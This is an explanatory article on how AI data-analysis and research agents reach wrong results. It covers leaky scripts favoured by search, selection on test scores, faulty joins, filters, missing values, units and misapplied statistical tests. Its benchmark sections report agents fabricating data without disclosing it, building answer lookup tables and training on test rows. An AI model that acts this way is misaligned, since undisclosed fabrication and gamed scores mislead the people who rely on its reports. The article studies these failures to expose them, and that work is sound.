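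A more ordinary problem is that agents score their scripts inconsistently. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran agents on past prediction competitions, mainly with GLM 5.2, a strong open model. They compared picking the final submission by the agent's own validation score with picking it by the hidden test score. The submission picked by validation score ranked 6.8 percentile points lower on the human leaderboard when the candidates came from many independent attempts, but only 1.9 points lower when they came from one long session. They tentatively suggest that this is because each independent attempt makes its own validation split, so a worse model with an easy split can outscore a better one. These gaps somewhat overstate the loss, because picking the best of several submissions by hidden test score also benefits from luck.

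*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a research agent built at Meta. When the agent made its own splits and reported its own scores, it beat 56.8% of human competitors after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. When a separate program scored every script on the same hidden rows, the agent beat 71.8% and 76.0%. Choosing the final script on the rows used in the search worked almost as well as choosing it on fresh rows. The paper concludes that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused most of the decline that earlier work had blamed on overfitting.

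### Why a search keeps the broken script

Luck can add only a few points to a score on 1,000 rows, but a leak or a bug can add far more. A search that keeps the highest-scoring script therefore favours faulty ones.

Suppose an agent writes 50 scripts whose true accuracy is 80% and scores them on 1,000 rows. Each script has a 2% chance of containing a leak that adds ten points to its score. The best leak-free script will score about 82.8% and a leaky one about 90%, so the agent will almost always keep a leaky script if there is one. The chance that at least one of the 50 leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, so the agent will probably end up with a leaky script even though only about one script in 50 leaks. Harmless mistakes, such as scaling on all rows, are not favoured in this way because they do not raise the score.

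A final test of the winner on fresh rows removes the inflation in its score due to luck, but it cannot expose a leak that those rows share, such as a column recorded after the outcome.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give a real example of a broken script that a search kept. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The agent measured its predictions by log-loss, which compares predicted probabilities with what happened. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third scores 1.10. In simplified form, the fault was this:

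```python
outcomes = ["winner_model_a", "winner_model_b", "winner_tie"]

# wrong: idxmax returns column names, but the next line expects 0, 1 or 2
y = train[outcomes].idxmax(axis=1).values
log_loss(y[val], predictions, labels=[0, 1, 2])   # 0.0 for any predictions

# corrected: argmax returns 0, 1 or 2
y = train[outcomes].to_numpy().argmax(axis=1)
log_loss(y[val], predictions, labels=[0, 1, 2])
```

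The labels were text but the expected labels were numbers, so nothing matched and the function returned 0.0, a perfect score, without an error. A person might well distrust such a result on human preferences, but the search program ranked the script first, and no later script could beat it.

In AIRA2, later scripts are also likely to inherit the faults of a script with a false top score, because AIRA2 writes new scripts by modifying or combining earlier ones and favours those that score well. Under its selection formula, the top script among ten is the first one picked as a starting point 45% of the time.

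Scoring scripts in a separate program prevents this particular bug, but it does not prevent every shortcut. On a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read the code and found problems with five of the 11:

- On a test of financial questions, the agent downloaded the original dataset, built a lookup table of the answers and scored a perfect 1.0. The published best was 0.78.
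- On a language task, it trained on rows that were also the benchmark's test rows.
- On a programming task, it used a model that had probably seen the benchmark in its own training.
- On two tasks about the meaning of sentence pairs, it started from models already trained for a very similar purpose. This is a milder fault, because the agent did not use the test answers.

Hiding the labels did not help with the financial questions because the answers were public. The six sound results came mostly from tasks where the agent had to train a model from scratch.

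### Four experiments on AI research systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether automated research systems make favourable choices of this kind. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results.

A language model may have seen the answers to any public benchmark, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each row is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. The rule combines several conditions, for example that the sequence contains exactly three triangles and that its fourth symbol is red.

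**Choice of benchmark.** The systems had to choose four of 20 versions of the task, which ranged from easy to hard. Random five-letter names hid the difficulty, but the systems could see the best known accuracy on each version, which was higher for easier ones. Agent Laboratory mostly did not use these accuracies. In 82.4% of the runs that made a choice, it took the first four names on the list, whose order changed from run to run. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the versions. When Luo and colleagues removed the accuracies, that share fell to 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. This part of the study examined only the systems' plans, not finished experiments.

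Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a model that has learned the hidden rule perfectly then gets only 80% or 70% of the test labels right, because every flipped label counts as an error. A score well above that ceiling means the system has used the test labels or changed the data. The test set had 10,000 rows, so chance could move a score by only about half a percentage point.

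Neither system looked at the test labels in any of its 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, scoring 71.0%, because its code used only part of the supplied data. In another run it made up a dataset, and the reason recorded in its log was faster prototyping. That run scored 66.0%, below the ceiling, so a check against the ceiling could not have revealed the made-up data. Neither run's paper mentioned the change in data.

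The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five runs, four of them with scores between 97% and 100%. The instructions included a script for loading the full dataset, but the system had used part of the data or made up its own. A made-up dataset has no flipped labels unless the code adds them, so a score of 100% becomes possible. Some of the papers did not disclose the replacement. Their reported accuracy was measured on a different dataset from the one readers would assume, which is a silent methodological error even if every later step is correct.

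Comparing scores with the ceiling is a strict test for large leaks but can easily miss small ones. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54%, not far above guessing, so a leak could have added many points to those scores without reaching the ceiling. Picking the best of 20 models on 10,000 test rows would add less than a point, too little for this test to detect.

**Choice of metric.** To test whether the systems would report only favourable results, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many different colours. They could lower either measure relative to the other by flipping labels only among the sequences with the most shapes or the most colours.

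They found no evidence of deliberate misuse. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. When the colour measure came first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape measure, which made the results look better, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures, but in many other runs it replaced them with measures nobody had asked for, such as the training loss.

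Both systems run several experiments and then select the most promising one. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing experiments that ranked in the same order on the training and validation data as on the test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A selection step that did not use test scores would select the same experiments before and after this change.

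| Experiment selected | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. The shift away from the best experiment is ambiguous, since a careful scientist might also distrust a model that does well in validation and badly on the test. But that caution doesn't justify choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation scores for its high test score, as the AI Scientist v2 did in almost half of the trials.

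The swap shows which scores the selection step favors, but not how much selection inflates a published result. With five similar models and 10,000 test rows, the formula gives an inflation of only half a point. The harm is greater when the test set is small or when broken code gives one of the five experiments a high test score.

### Tests on newer models

These results describe systems from 2025. Luo and colleagues used the default models of both systems, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2 because the original choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had been retired. Today's models are far more capable, but a better model would not change the fact that both systems pass test results to the selection step by design.

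*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) is the closest repetition on 2026 models. It reused the symbol task with a 70% ceiling and tested seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no use of test data in 21 runs across three tasks, and no selective reporting of metrics in another 21. With so few runs, the true rate of either fault could still be as high as about 13%. *SciIntegrity-Bench* did not repeat the swapped-score experiment because its simple agent had no separate selection step. That experiment appears to have no published repetition on 2026 models.

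Made-up data remains a problem. Yang and colleagues asked the same seven models to analyse files that were empty or held far too little data. The models completed the analysis with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs, and in 13 of these they did not disclose it. In one case, the file had nine column headings and no rows, but Claude reported loading 2,400 rows and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the data.

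The instructions in those runs forbade the models to stop or report failure. Without that pressure, the models still made up data in 35 of 63 runs but concealed the fabrication in only two. This situation is harsher than the one in Luo and colleagues' study, where the real data were available and complete.

Developers have seen the same fault outside such tests. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), an account of AI agents for the Earth sciences, describes agents that, when a download failed, filled variables with random numbers and named them like climate model output. Early versions also presented invented data with high confidence while citing real datasets.

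Some agents have behaved better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which researchers read all the code and every exchange with the model. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, although seven of 11 respondents had expected the agents to cherry-pick or search for significant results. The agents also dropped attractive early claims when the results did not support them.

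## Wrong rows, joins, missing values and units

A pipeline can split its rows properly, use the test data only once and still give a wrong result if the table it works on is wrong. Before fitting a model, a script joins tables, filters rows, fills in missing values and computes totals. Each of these steps can change what a column means without raising an error.

### A join that multiplies rows

A join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared column, the key. If a key value occurs once in the first table and three times in the second, the joined table repeats the first table's row three times. Suppose a shop has two orders of $100. Ann's order has one item line and Ben's has three. Joining the orders to the item lines gives this table:

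| order_id | customer | amount | item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 100 | lamp |
| 2 | Ben | 100 | desk |
| 2 | Ben | 100 | chair |
| 2 | Ben | 100 | rug |

The amounts now add up to $400, although the shop took only $200. A script that computes each customer's spending from the joined table gets Ben's total wrong:

```python
# wrong: repeats an order's amount on each of its item lines
lines = orders.merge(items, on="order_id")
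spend = lines.groupby("customer")["amount"].sum()    # Ann 100, Ben 300

# corrected: adds up the orders before any join
spend = orders.groupby("customer")["amount"].sum()   # Ann 100, Ben 100
```

Counting each distinct amount once is not a safe repair. Both orders cost $100, so the total would fall to $100.

The faulty feature is each order's amount multiplied by its number of item lines. Suppose every customer places one order this year and will spend exactly the same amount next year. The orders average $100 with a standard deviation of $50, and half have one line and half have three, regardless of the amount. A linear regression that predicts next year's spending from the correct feature has a slope of 1 and an R² of 1. With the faulty feature, R² falls to 0.44 and the slope is much too small:

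```
slope = covariance(feature, target) / variance(feature)
      = (2 · 2,500) / (5 · 2,500 + 1 · 100²)
      = 5,000 / 22,500 = 0.22
```

Here 2,500 is the variance of the amounts, and the number of lines has mean 2, mean square 5 and variance 1. The fitted model predicts that Ann will spend $78 and Ben $122, but both will spend $100.

The error doesn't show in the test score, because the same code builds the training and test features. R² is about 0.44 on both sets, so an analyst may conclude that spending is hard to predict. If the shop later gives the model correct totals, the predictions will be 22% too low on average.

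Some scripts skip the grouping and fit the model on the joined rows. Copies of one order can then end up in both the training and test data, and customers with many rows count more than others. *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (Huang, Damalapati and Wu, 2023) gives an example with one man and one woman. After joins to advertisement views and purchases, the woman has six times as many rows as the man, so a balanced table becomes 86% female.

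But a join sometimes should repeat values. To compute revenue from a price list and a purchase history, a query must repeat each product's price for every purchase of that product. In another example by Huang and colleagues, the correct revenue is $70, but the analysis tool Tableau added up the price list and returned $85. A rule against joins that add rows would reject some correct code. The analyst has to know whether an amount describes an order, an item line or a product.

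### A join that drops rows

By default, `merge` in pandas, the usual Python library for tables, performs an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables. If `recent_orders` has one row for each customer who ordered last month, the other customers disappear:

```python
# wrong: keeps only customers who ordered last month
table = customers.merge(recent_orders, on="customer_id")

# corrected: keeps every customer and records zero orders for the rest
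table = customers.merge(recent_orders, on="customer_id", how="left")
table["n_orders"] = table["n_orders"].fillna(0)
```

Dropping unmatched rows matters most when the lack of a match is related to the target. Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers left the shop, and 250 of those 300 placed no order in their last month, compared with 50 of the 700 who stayed. The inner join keeps 50 customers who left and 650 who stayed, so the share who left falls from 30% to 7%. The join also removes these customers from the test data, so the model's score doesn't measure how well it identifies the people the shop most wants to find.

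An empty key has the same effect. In the revenue example by Huang and colleagues, one purchase has no payment method, so an inner join to the table of payment methods removes it and reduces revenue from $70 to $40. The join may not be needed. The models' errors listed in *SDE-SQL* (2025), a paper on generating database queries with language models, include unnecessary joins that leave no rows. An empty result is easier to notice than a total that is missing one purchase.

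Joining on the wrong key can drop rows and attach the wrong information. One incorrect query in *SQLens* (2025) was meant to count the female clients in a Czech district. It matched client numbers to account numbers, although the client table already contained the district. Client 17 is unrelated to account 17, but the numbers match, so the database returns a count without an error.

### Filters that match nothing or too much

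A filter can fail because its value does not occur in the data. If the country column contains only "USA" and "Canada", a search for "United States" finds no rows. The count is zero, which can be a believable answer. The opposite filter is harder to notice because it returns a full table:

```python
# wrong: the column says "USA", so this removes nobody
abroad = customers[customers["country"] != "United States"]

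# wrong: the feature is 0 in every row
customers["is_us"] = (customers["country"] == "United States").astype(int)

# corrected: uses the value that occurs in the column
abroad = customers[customers["country"] != "USA"]
customers["is_us"] = (customers["country"] == "USA").astype(int)
```

A model fitted with the all-zero feature runs normally but learns nothing from it, and the model's documentation would still list country as an input.

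Other filters match too many rows. The consultancy AIMultiple describes a question whose correct answer was the state of Georgia. MiniMax M3.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 searched for any college name containing "Mercer", so they also returned Mercer County Community College in New Jersey. Several other recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Opus 5.5, returned only the correct state.

Sometimes the correct answer requires a filter that the question doesn't mention. A population table may have a row for men, a row for women and a row for the total, so the column's sum counts everyone twice. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about real government data. Among the wrong answers from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest category, at 32.4%, was failure to apply such unstated conditions. Another 23.2% were transformation errors, such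 as treating "1,234,567" as text or misreading day-first dates.

If a script reads day-first dates as month-first and converts impossible dates to blanks, it loses every date after the 12th of the month. Only 144 of the 365 dates in a year remain, and 132 of those have the day and month swapped.

### Missing values filled with zero

Filling a gap with zero is right when the gap means "none", as with the number of orders above, but wrong when a quantity exists and nobody recorded it. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of faulty tables, gives an example with three taxi rides. The fares are $18.50, $25.00 and $28.75, and the distances are 5.3, 8.2 and 7.0 miles, so the average fare is $72.25 / 20.5 = $3.52 per mile. If the second distance is missing and a script replaces it with zero, the average rises to $72.25 / 12.3 = $5.87 per mile.

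The same error can occur in code that contains no zero:

```python
# wrong: sum() skips the blank distance but still counts that ride's fare
rides["fare"].sum() / rides["miles"].sum()      # 5.87

# corrected: uses only rides with both numbers
known = rides.dropna(subset=["fare", "miles"])
known["fare"].sum() / known["miles"].sum()      # 3.84
```

The corrected figure still differs from $3.52 because it leaves out a cheap ride. Dropping rows is reasonable when gaps occur at random, but they often don't. Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, used a table of 40 orders, 18 of which had not yet shipped. Averaging delivery time over the other 22 leaves out orders that may turn out to be the slowest. In Rosidi's table of Olympic athletes, a blank in the medal column means the athlete won no medal in that event, so dropping those rows would leave only medallists.

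Some tables have the reverse problem, a number that stands for a missing value. A placeholder of 9999 in a column of ages usually produces an absurd average. A placeholder of −1 is easier to miss. If 10 of 100 people have −1 as their age and the others average 40 years, the computed average is 35.9.

### Mixed units

A column can also combine numbers that measure the same thing on different scales. If a cell contains "154 lb", arithmetic on the column usually fails, and the obvious repair removes the text along with the information it carried:

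```python
number = df["weight"].str.extract(r"([\d.]+)")[0].astype(float)

# wrong: 154 lb and 154 kg both become 154
df["weight_kg"] = number

# corrected: converts pounds before dropping the unit
is_lb = df["weight"].str.contains("lb|pound", na=False)
df["weight_kg"] = number.mask(is_lb, number * 0.4536)
```

Suppose the true weights average 70 kg with a standard deviation of 10, and a random tenth of the rows are in pounds. The faulty column averages 78 with a standard deviation of 28, so most of its variation comes from the units. If one clinic records weight in pounds and also treats sicker patients, a model can use the inflated numbers as a marker for that clinic, and its score may even improve.

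### An average over the wrong unit of observation

The unit of observation is what one row describes, such as an order, a customer or a visit, and joins often change it. In the table of Ann's and Ben's orders, the average amount is still $100 after the join, because both orders cost the same. If Ben's three-line order had cost $300, the average order would be $200, but the average over the joined rows would be (100 + 3 · 300) / 4 = $250. Orders with more lines tend to cost more, so this error usually raises the average.

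Counting has the same problem. Rosidi's Olympic file has one row per athlete per event, so counting its 352 rows overstates the number of athletes, which is 336. Averaging averages changes the unit in the other direction, from orders to customers. If one customer places one order of $100 and another places nine of $20, the average order is $28, but the average of the two customers' averages is $60. Both figures are legitimate, but labelling one as the other is an error.

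Some tables have no consistent unit of observation. A sales table that Rosidi used should have one row per region and year, but it lists two different figures for one region in 2015, 173.46 and 126.78. Adding them gives 300.24, which neither record supports. In a similar case from *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 added two conflicting records for one product and returned a total of 1,176. Using only one of the records would have given 1,151 or 1,133. Code can't determine which record is right, so the model should have reported the conflict.

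### Tests on faulty tables

Benchmarks that put known faults into clean tables show how often models handle them correctly. Gu and colleagues wrote 53 tasks and altered up to 10% of the rows in each table, so that ignoring the fault would make the calculation fail or give a wrong answer. The models could run Python, and their instructions warned them about all five kinds of fault. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models from 2025.

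| Table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 84.9 | 98.1 |
| Missing values | 50.9 | 73.6 | 37.7 |
| Placeholders and invalid entries | 54.7 | 54.7 | 41.5 |
| Extreme values | 83.3 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
| Mixed formats and units | 79.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Contradictory columns | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.4 |

The models often applied a routine fix, such as dropping every incomplete row, without working out what was wrong with the data. Dropping rows is the wrong fix when the table has enough information to restore the missing value, such as a body mass index that can be calculated from height and weight. o4-mini got 67.6% of the tasks that required dropping rows right, but only 44.8% of those that required restoring or replacing values.

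*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Using code, five models, including GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, answered 32.6 to 59.7% of questions correctly across clean and faulty tables. The researchers also gave three of the models three versions of the same tables. Accuracy was 25 to 47% on the original faulty tables, 34 to 58% when each relevant error was marked, and 93 to 98% when people had already repaired the tables. The models could therefore do the calculation, but they often failed to handle the errors correctly even when these were marked.

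The models in both studies are small or more than a year old, so today's best models would probably do better. But Shi and colleagues found a related weakness in stronger models. They removed or contradicted information so that questions no longer had a supported answer, then scored eight models on whether they refused or asked for clarification. Answers that mentioned the problem but still speculated got half credit. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 24.21%. Models sometimes invented a substitute for a missing column.

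### An audit of failed runs

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DS-STAR, a complete data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks from the KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep benchmarks. The agent scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure.

The researchers assigned each of the 405 errors to one of five categories. The percentages below are shares of all answers DS-STAR delivered, including correct ones.

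| Main error | Share of delivered answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output, or fabricated or unsupported data | about 11.8% together |
| All silent errors | 41.8% |

One task asked for two top-five lists side by side. The agent combined them without saying which entries belonged together, so the result paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and had 5 × 5 = 25 rows:

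```python
# wrong: pairs every entry with every other entry
both = top_a.merge(top_b, how="cross")

# corrected: pairs first with first, second with second
both = top_a.merge(top_b, on="rank")
```

In another run, an inner join dropped an entire year. The join succeeded, and nothing in the agent's output drew attention to the gap.

The 69.8% is a share of failures, not of all the agent's answers. Zero-scored runs cannot establish the overall rate of silent errors, because a run that earned partial credit may also contain one, and a run can reach the right number by a wrong method. The audit may also count a correct answer as an error if the benchmark's answer key is wrong. Benchmark tasks differ from everyday requests, so the 41.8% applies only to this agent on these tasks.

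The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, DS-STAR's score on KramaBench rose only from 0.484 to 0.530, but that score does not measure how many of the remaining failures were silent. Yan and colleagues also had an interest in finding such errors, since they built a competing runtime that checks an agent's operations. The runtime is also named RADAR but is unrelated to the benchmark.

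### Computations that drift from the request

Many of these errors have the same form: the request specifies one computation and the code performs another. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, illustrate this with a request for the region with the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The code can depart from the request at several points:

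| The request | What the code may do instead |
|---|---|
| Average revenue per customer | Compute total revenue |
| No trial accounts | Include them |
| Customer's region | Group by sales office |
| Last fiscal quarter | Use the calendar quarter |
| Each customer's own revenue | Match customers by name instead of by ID |

Any of these can change which region ranks first. If the North has 100 customers and $50,000 in revenue, and the South has 40 customers and $32,000, the North leads on total revenue but the South leads on revenue per customer, with $800 against $500. The reader sees only a region's name, and either name looks equally plausible. The explanation may even say that the analysis excluded trial accounts when the query included them.

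Rosidi found a simple case with GPT-5.6 Terra. When asked for the average delivery time, the model measured from shipping to arrival and answered 2.6 days. Measured from the order date, the average was 6.09 days. Rosidi considers only the second figure correct, but a warehouse manager might well want the first. The model's mistake was to present 2.6 days as the delivery time without saying that it counted from shipping.

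Dutta and Moharir also measured drift in the queries Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for 100 database questions under three kinds of instructions. Between 82 and 84% of the queries ran, but only 20 to 24% gave the reference answer. They compared each query's joins, filters, groupings and calculations with those of a reference query. Of the correct answers, 45.8 to 59.1% came from queries that failed this comparison.

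A query that returns correct results now can return wrong ones later, when the data changes. For example, a query that doesn't exclude trial accounts is correct only until the first customer opens one.

The percentages are rough because each is based on only 20 to 24 correct answers. For the lowest, 45.8%, the 95% interval runs from 25.6 to 67.2%. The automatic checker could also reject a valid query written differently from the reference. Reference queries are sometimes wrong too. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes corrections to reference queries that mishandled missing data, left out a necessary join or returned only one of several tied rows.

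## A model or test that does not fit the question

A script can produce a wrong result from a table with the right rows and values if it uses a test whose assumptions do not hold, or if it answers a different question from the one in the request. This can happen even when every line is an ordinary call to a well-tested library.

### Repeated measurements treated as independent

Most formulas for the standard error, the typical chance error of an estimate, assume independent rows. Repeated measurements of the same person break this assumption because they resemble each other. Suppose ten patients have 100 blood pressure readings each, and any two readings from one patient have a correlation of 0.3. The table has 1,000 rows but carries far less information than readings from 1,000 people. The design effect measures the loss:

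```
design effect         = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ   = 1 + 99 · 0.3  = 30.7
effective sample size = n / design effect = 1,000 / 30.7  = 33
```

Here m is the number of readings per patient, ρ is the correlation between two readings from the same patient, and n is the total number of readings. If the readings were independent with variance σ², the average of one patient's m readings would have variance σ²/m. But each reading has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the patient's other m − 1 readings, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, or 30.7 in this example. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so a script that treats the 1,000 readings as independent reports a standard error that is too small by a factor of √30.7 ≈ 5.5.

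If the readings have a standard deviation of 15, the script gives the average a 95% margin of error of ±0.9, when it should be at least ±5.2. Now suppose five of the patients take a drug that does nothing, and the script compares them with the rest. A test at the usual 5% level should find a false effect in 5% of such studies, but with standard errors this small it finds one in about 72%.

Taking more readings per patient would add little to the effective sample size, which is already 27 with ten readings each and cannot exceed 10/0.3, or 33.3, however many are taken. A substantial increase would require more patients.

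```python
# wrong: treats 1,000 readings as 1,000 independent patients
smf.ols("pressure ~ drug", data=readings).fit()

# corrected: averages each patient's readings, then compares ten patients
patients = readings.groupby(["patient_id", "drug"], as_index=False)["pressure"].mean()
smf.ols("pressure ~ drug", data=patients).fit()
```

Both versions estimate the same difference between the groups, so the error affects only the standard error and the p-value. Another remedy is a mixed model, which gives each patient a separate baseline. *Ellipsoid Zone Integrity and Visual Function in Dry Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, a study of 116 eyes from 85 people, used a mixed model because two eyes of the same person are not independent. The problem is milder with only two measurements per person. At a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1.5, so the standard error is 18% too small.

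Ignoring the grouping can also hide a real effect. If each patient has 50 readings on the drug and 50 off it, the patient's usual blood pressure cancels out of the comparison. A script that treats the readings as independent then reports a standard error about 20% too large, provided the drug affects everyone equally.

### A test whose assumptions fail

A single extreme row can produce a significant result. Suppose two columns each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are uncorrelated over 99 rows. Adding one row with the value 10 in both columns raises the correlation to 0.50. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real association, is below one in a million. Spearman's test replaces each value with its rank, so each 10 becomes rank 100. If the other ranks are also uncorrelated, the correlation is 0.03 and the p-value is 0.77.

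*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made this error when asked whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity, the share of a sample that consists of cancer cells. The agent, GPT-5.4, noticed the outliers but still ran a linear regression and reported an association, whereas a rank test found none.

The example comes from the same paper as P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task supplies a question, a dataset and a description of the data, but does not name a test. The agent must choose one, run it in the statistical language R and decide whether the result is significant at the 5% level. The answer key comes from running the original analysis or a standard one, and experts reviewed every task. The 222 hard tasks either need a method with demanding assumptions or contain faults that the researchers added, such as outliers.

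A decision can be right by luck, so Miao and colleagues also scored the p-value. They converted it to a z-score, the number of standard errors from zero that would give that p-value, and accepted answers within 0.5 of the correct z-score. If the correct p-value is 0.03, for example, a p-value from about 0.008 to 0.05 passes. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved correctly in a single attempt.

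| Model | Easy: decision | Easy: decision and p-value | Hard: decision | Hard: decision and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4's decisions were not much better than chance (50%). Miao and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Fisher-R1-14B, on artificial tasks of this type, but it still matched the p-value on only a third of the hard tasks.

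A mismatched p-value doesn't prove that the analysis was wrong, since Miao and colleagues accept that several tests may be defensible for one question. Their review of individual failures is more informative. The 7-billion-parameter version of Fisher-R1 failed 213 tasks in one set of runs. It specified the wrong model or study design in 78 of them, including 29 where it used the wrong method, and mishandled faults in the data in 65. The reviewers found no case in which it made all these choices correctly but miscalculated the p-value.

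Different statistical tests can answer different questions about the same data. One of the artificial training tasks compares the response times of two groups of web servers, where a few requests take very long. Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives a p-value of 0.071. The Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether times in one group tend to be longer, gives 0.018. The task concerns the whole distribution of times, so its answer key uses Mann–Whitney. Welch's test would be better for an engineer who pays for total computing time and therefore cares about the average.

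### A score that hides the rare cases

Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a disease. A model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but detects none of the cases. A second model that detects 90 of the 100 cases but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people is about 95% accurate. A script that selects the model with the highest accuracy will therefore choose the first one.

```python
predicted = model.predict(X_test)

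# wrong: 0.99 for a model that never finds a case
accuracy_score(y_test, predicted)

# corrected: share of cases found, and share of alarms that are right
recall_score(y_test, predicted), precision_score(y_test, predicted)
```

The useful model has a recall of 90%, because it finds 90 of the 100 cases. Its precision is 15%, because 495 of its 585 alarms are false. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the next step is a cheap blood test, but not if it is surgery.

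AUC doesn't reveal the false alarms. It is 0.925 for this model and would be the same if half the population had the disease, because it is calculated by comparing pairs of one sick and one healthy person. Balancing the test data also hides the false alarms. If a script keeps equal numbers of sick and healthy people in the test set, the model's precision rises to 95%, far higher than it would be in a clinic where 1% of patients are sick.

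Even the right metric gives a wrong number if the code passes it the wrong kind of output:

```python
# wrong: predict() returns 0 or 1, and for a rare disease often only 0
roc_auc_score(y_test, model.predict(X_test))

# corrected: uses the predicted probabilities
roc_auc_score(y_test, model.predict_proba(X_test)[:, 1])
```

If a model gives every sick person a probability of 40% and every healthy person 1%, it ranks them perfectly and its AUC is 1. But `predict` turns any probability below 50% into 0, so every row gets the same label and an AUC computed from those labels is 0.5. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) removed the name of the metric from an agent's instructions for a ranking task of this sort, and the agent treated it as a yes-or-no task.

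### A prediction read as a cause

A model can predict well and still give bad advice about what to change. Suppose a hospital has 500 severely ill patients and 500 mildly ill ones, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severely ill:

| Patients | With the drug | Deaths | Without the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
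| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups, yet patients who take it die more often because they are sicker to begin with. A model whose only input is whether a patient took the drug predicts a 25% risk for treated patients and 16% for the rest. Both predictions are correct and will hold on test data as long as doctors keep prescribing in the same way. But it would be wrong to read the nine-point difference as the effect of the drug. If the hospital stopped using the drug, expected deaths would rise from 205 to 250.

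```python
# wrong as an effect: compares sicker patients with healthier ones
rate = patients.groupby("drug")["died"].mean()
rate[1] - rate[0]                                    # 0.09

# corrected: compares within each severity group, then averages
rate = patients.groupby(["severe", "drug"])["died"].mean().unstack()
share = patients["severe"].value_counts(normalize=True)
((rate[1] - rate[0]) * share).sum()                  # -0.075
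```

The correction works only if severity is the only reason treated and untreated patients differ, and the table cannot confirm that. Adding every available column can also bias the estimate. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, a model that includes blood pressure after treatment will attribute the benefit to blood pressure and make the drug look useless. That column might improve predictions, but a model used to estimate the drug's total effect must leave it out.

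### A misread task

All these choices depend on knowing what the request means. Stoisser and colleagues tested whether agents notice when a request is unclear. In 51 prediction tasks, they renamed the target column `val_1` or `val_2`, added a decoy under the other name, and told the agent to predict "value". Nothing in the files showed which column was meant. The decoy had the same values as the target in a different order, and in most tasks the other columns predicted the decoy about as well as the target.

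The five agents built a model for the wrong column in 39 to 63% of runs. Guessing would give the wrong column about half the time, so this range does not mean that the agents read the files badly. Their fault was not mentioning the guess. At most 4% of final answers flagged the choice in a way that let the user overrule it. In one bicycle rental task, an agent invented a combined target.

When the agents were allowed to ask one question first, the share of runs with the right target rose from 27% to 71% for GPT-5.4 and from 55% to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that missing information explains a large part of the loss.

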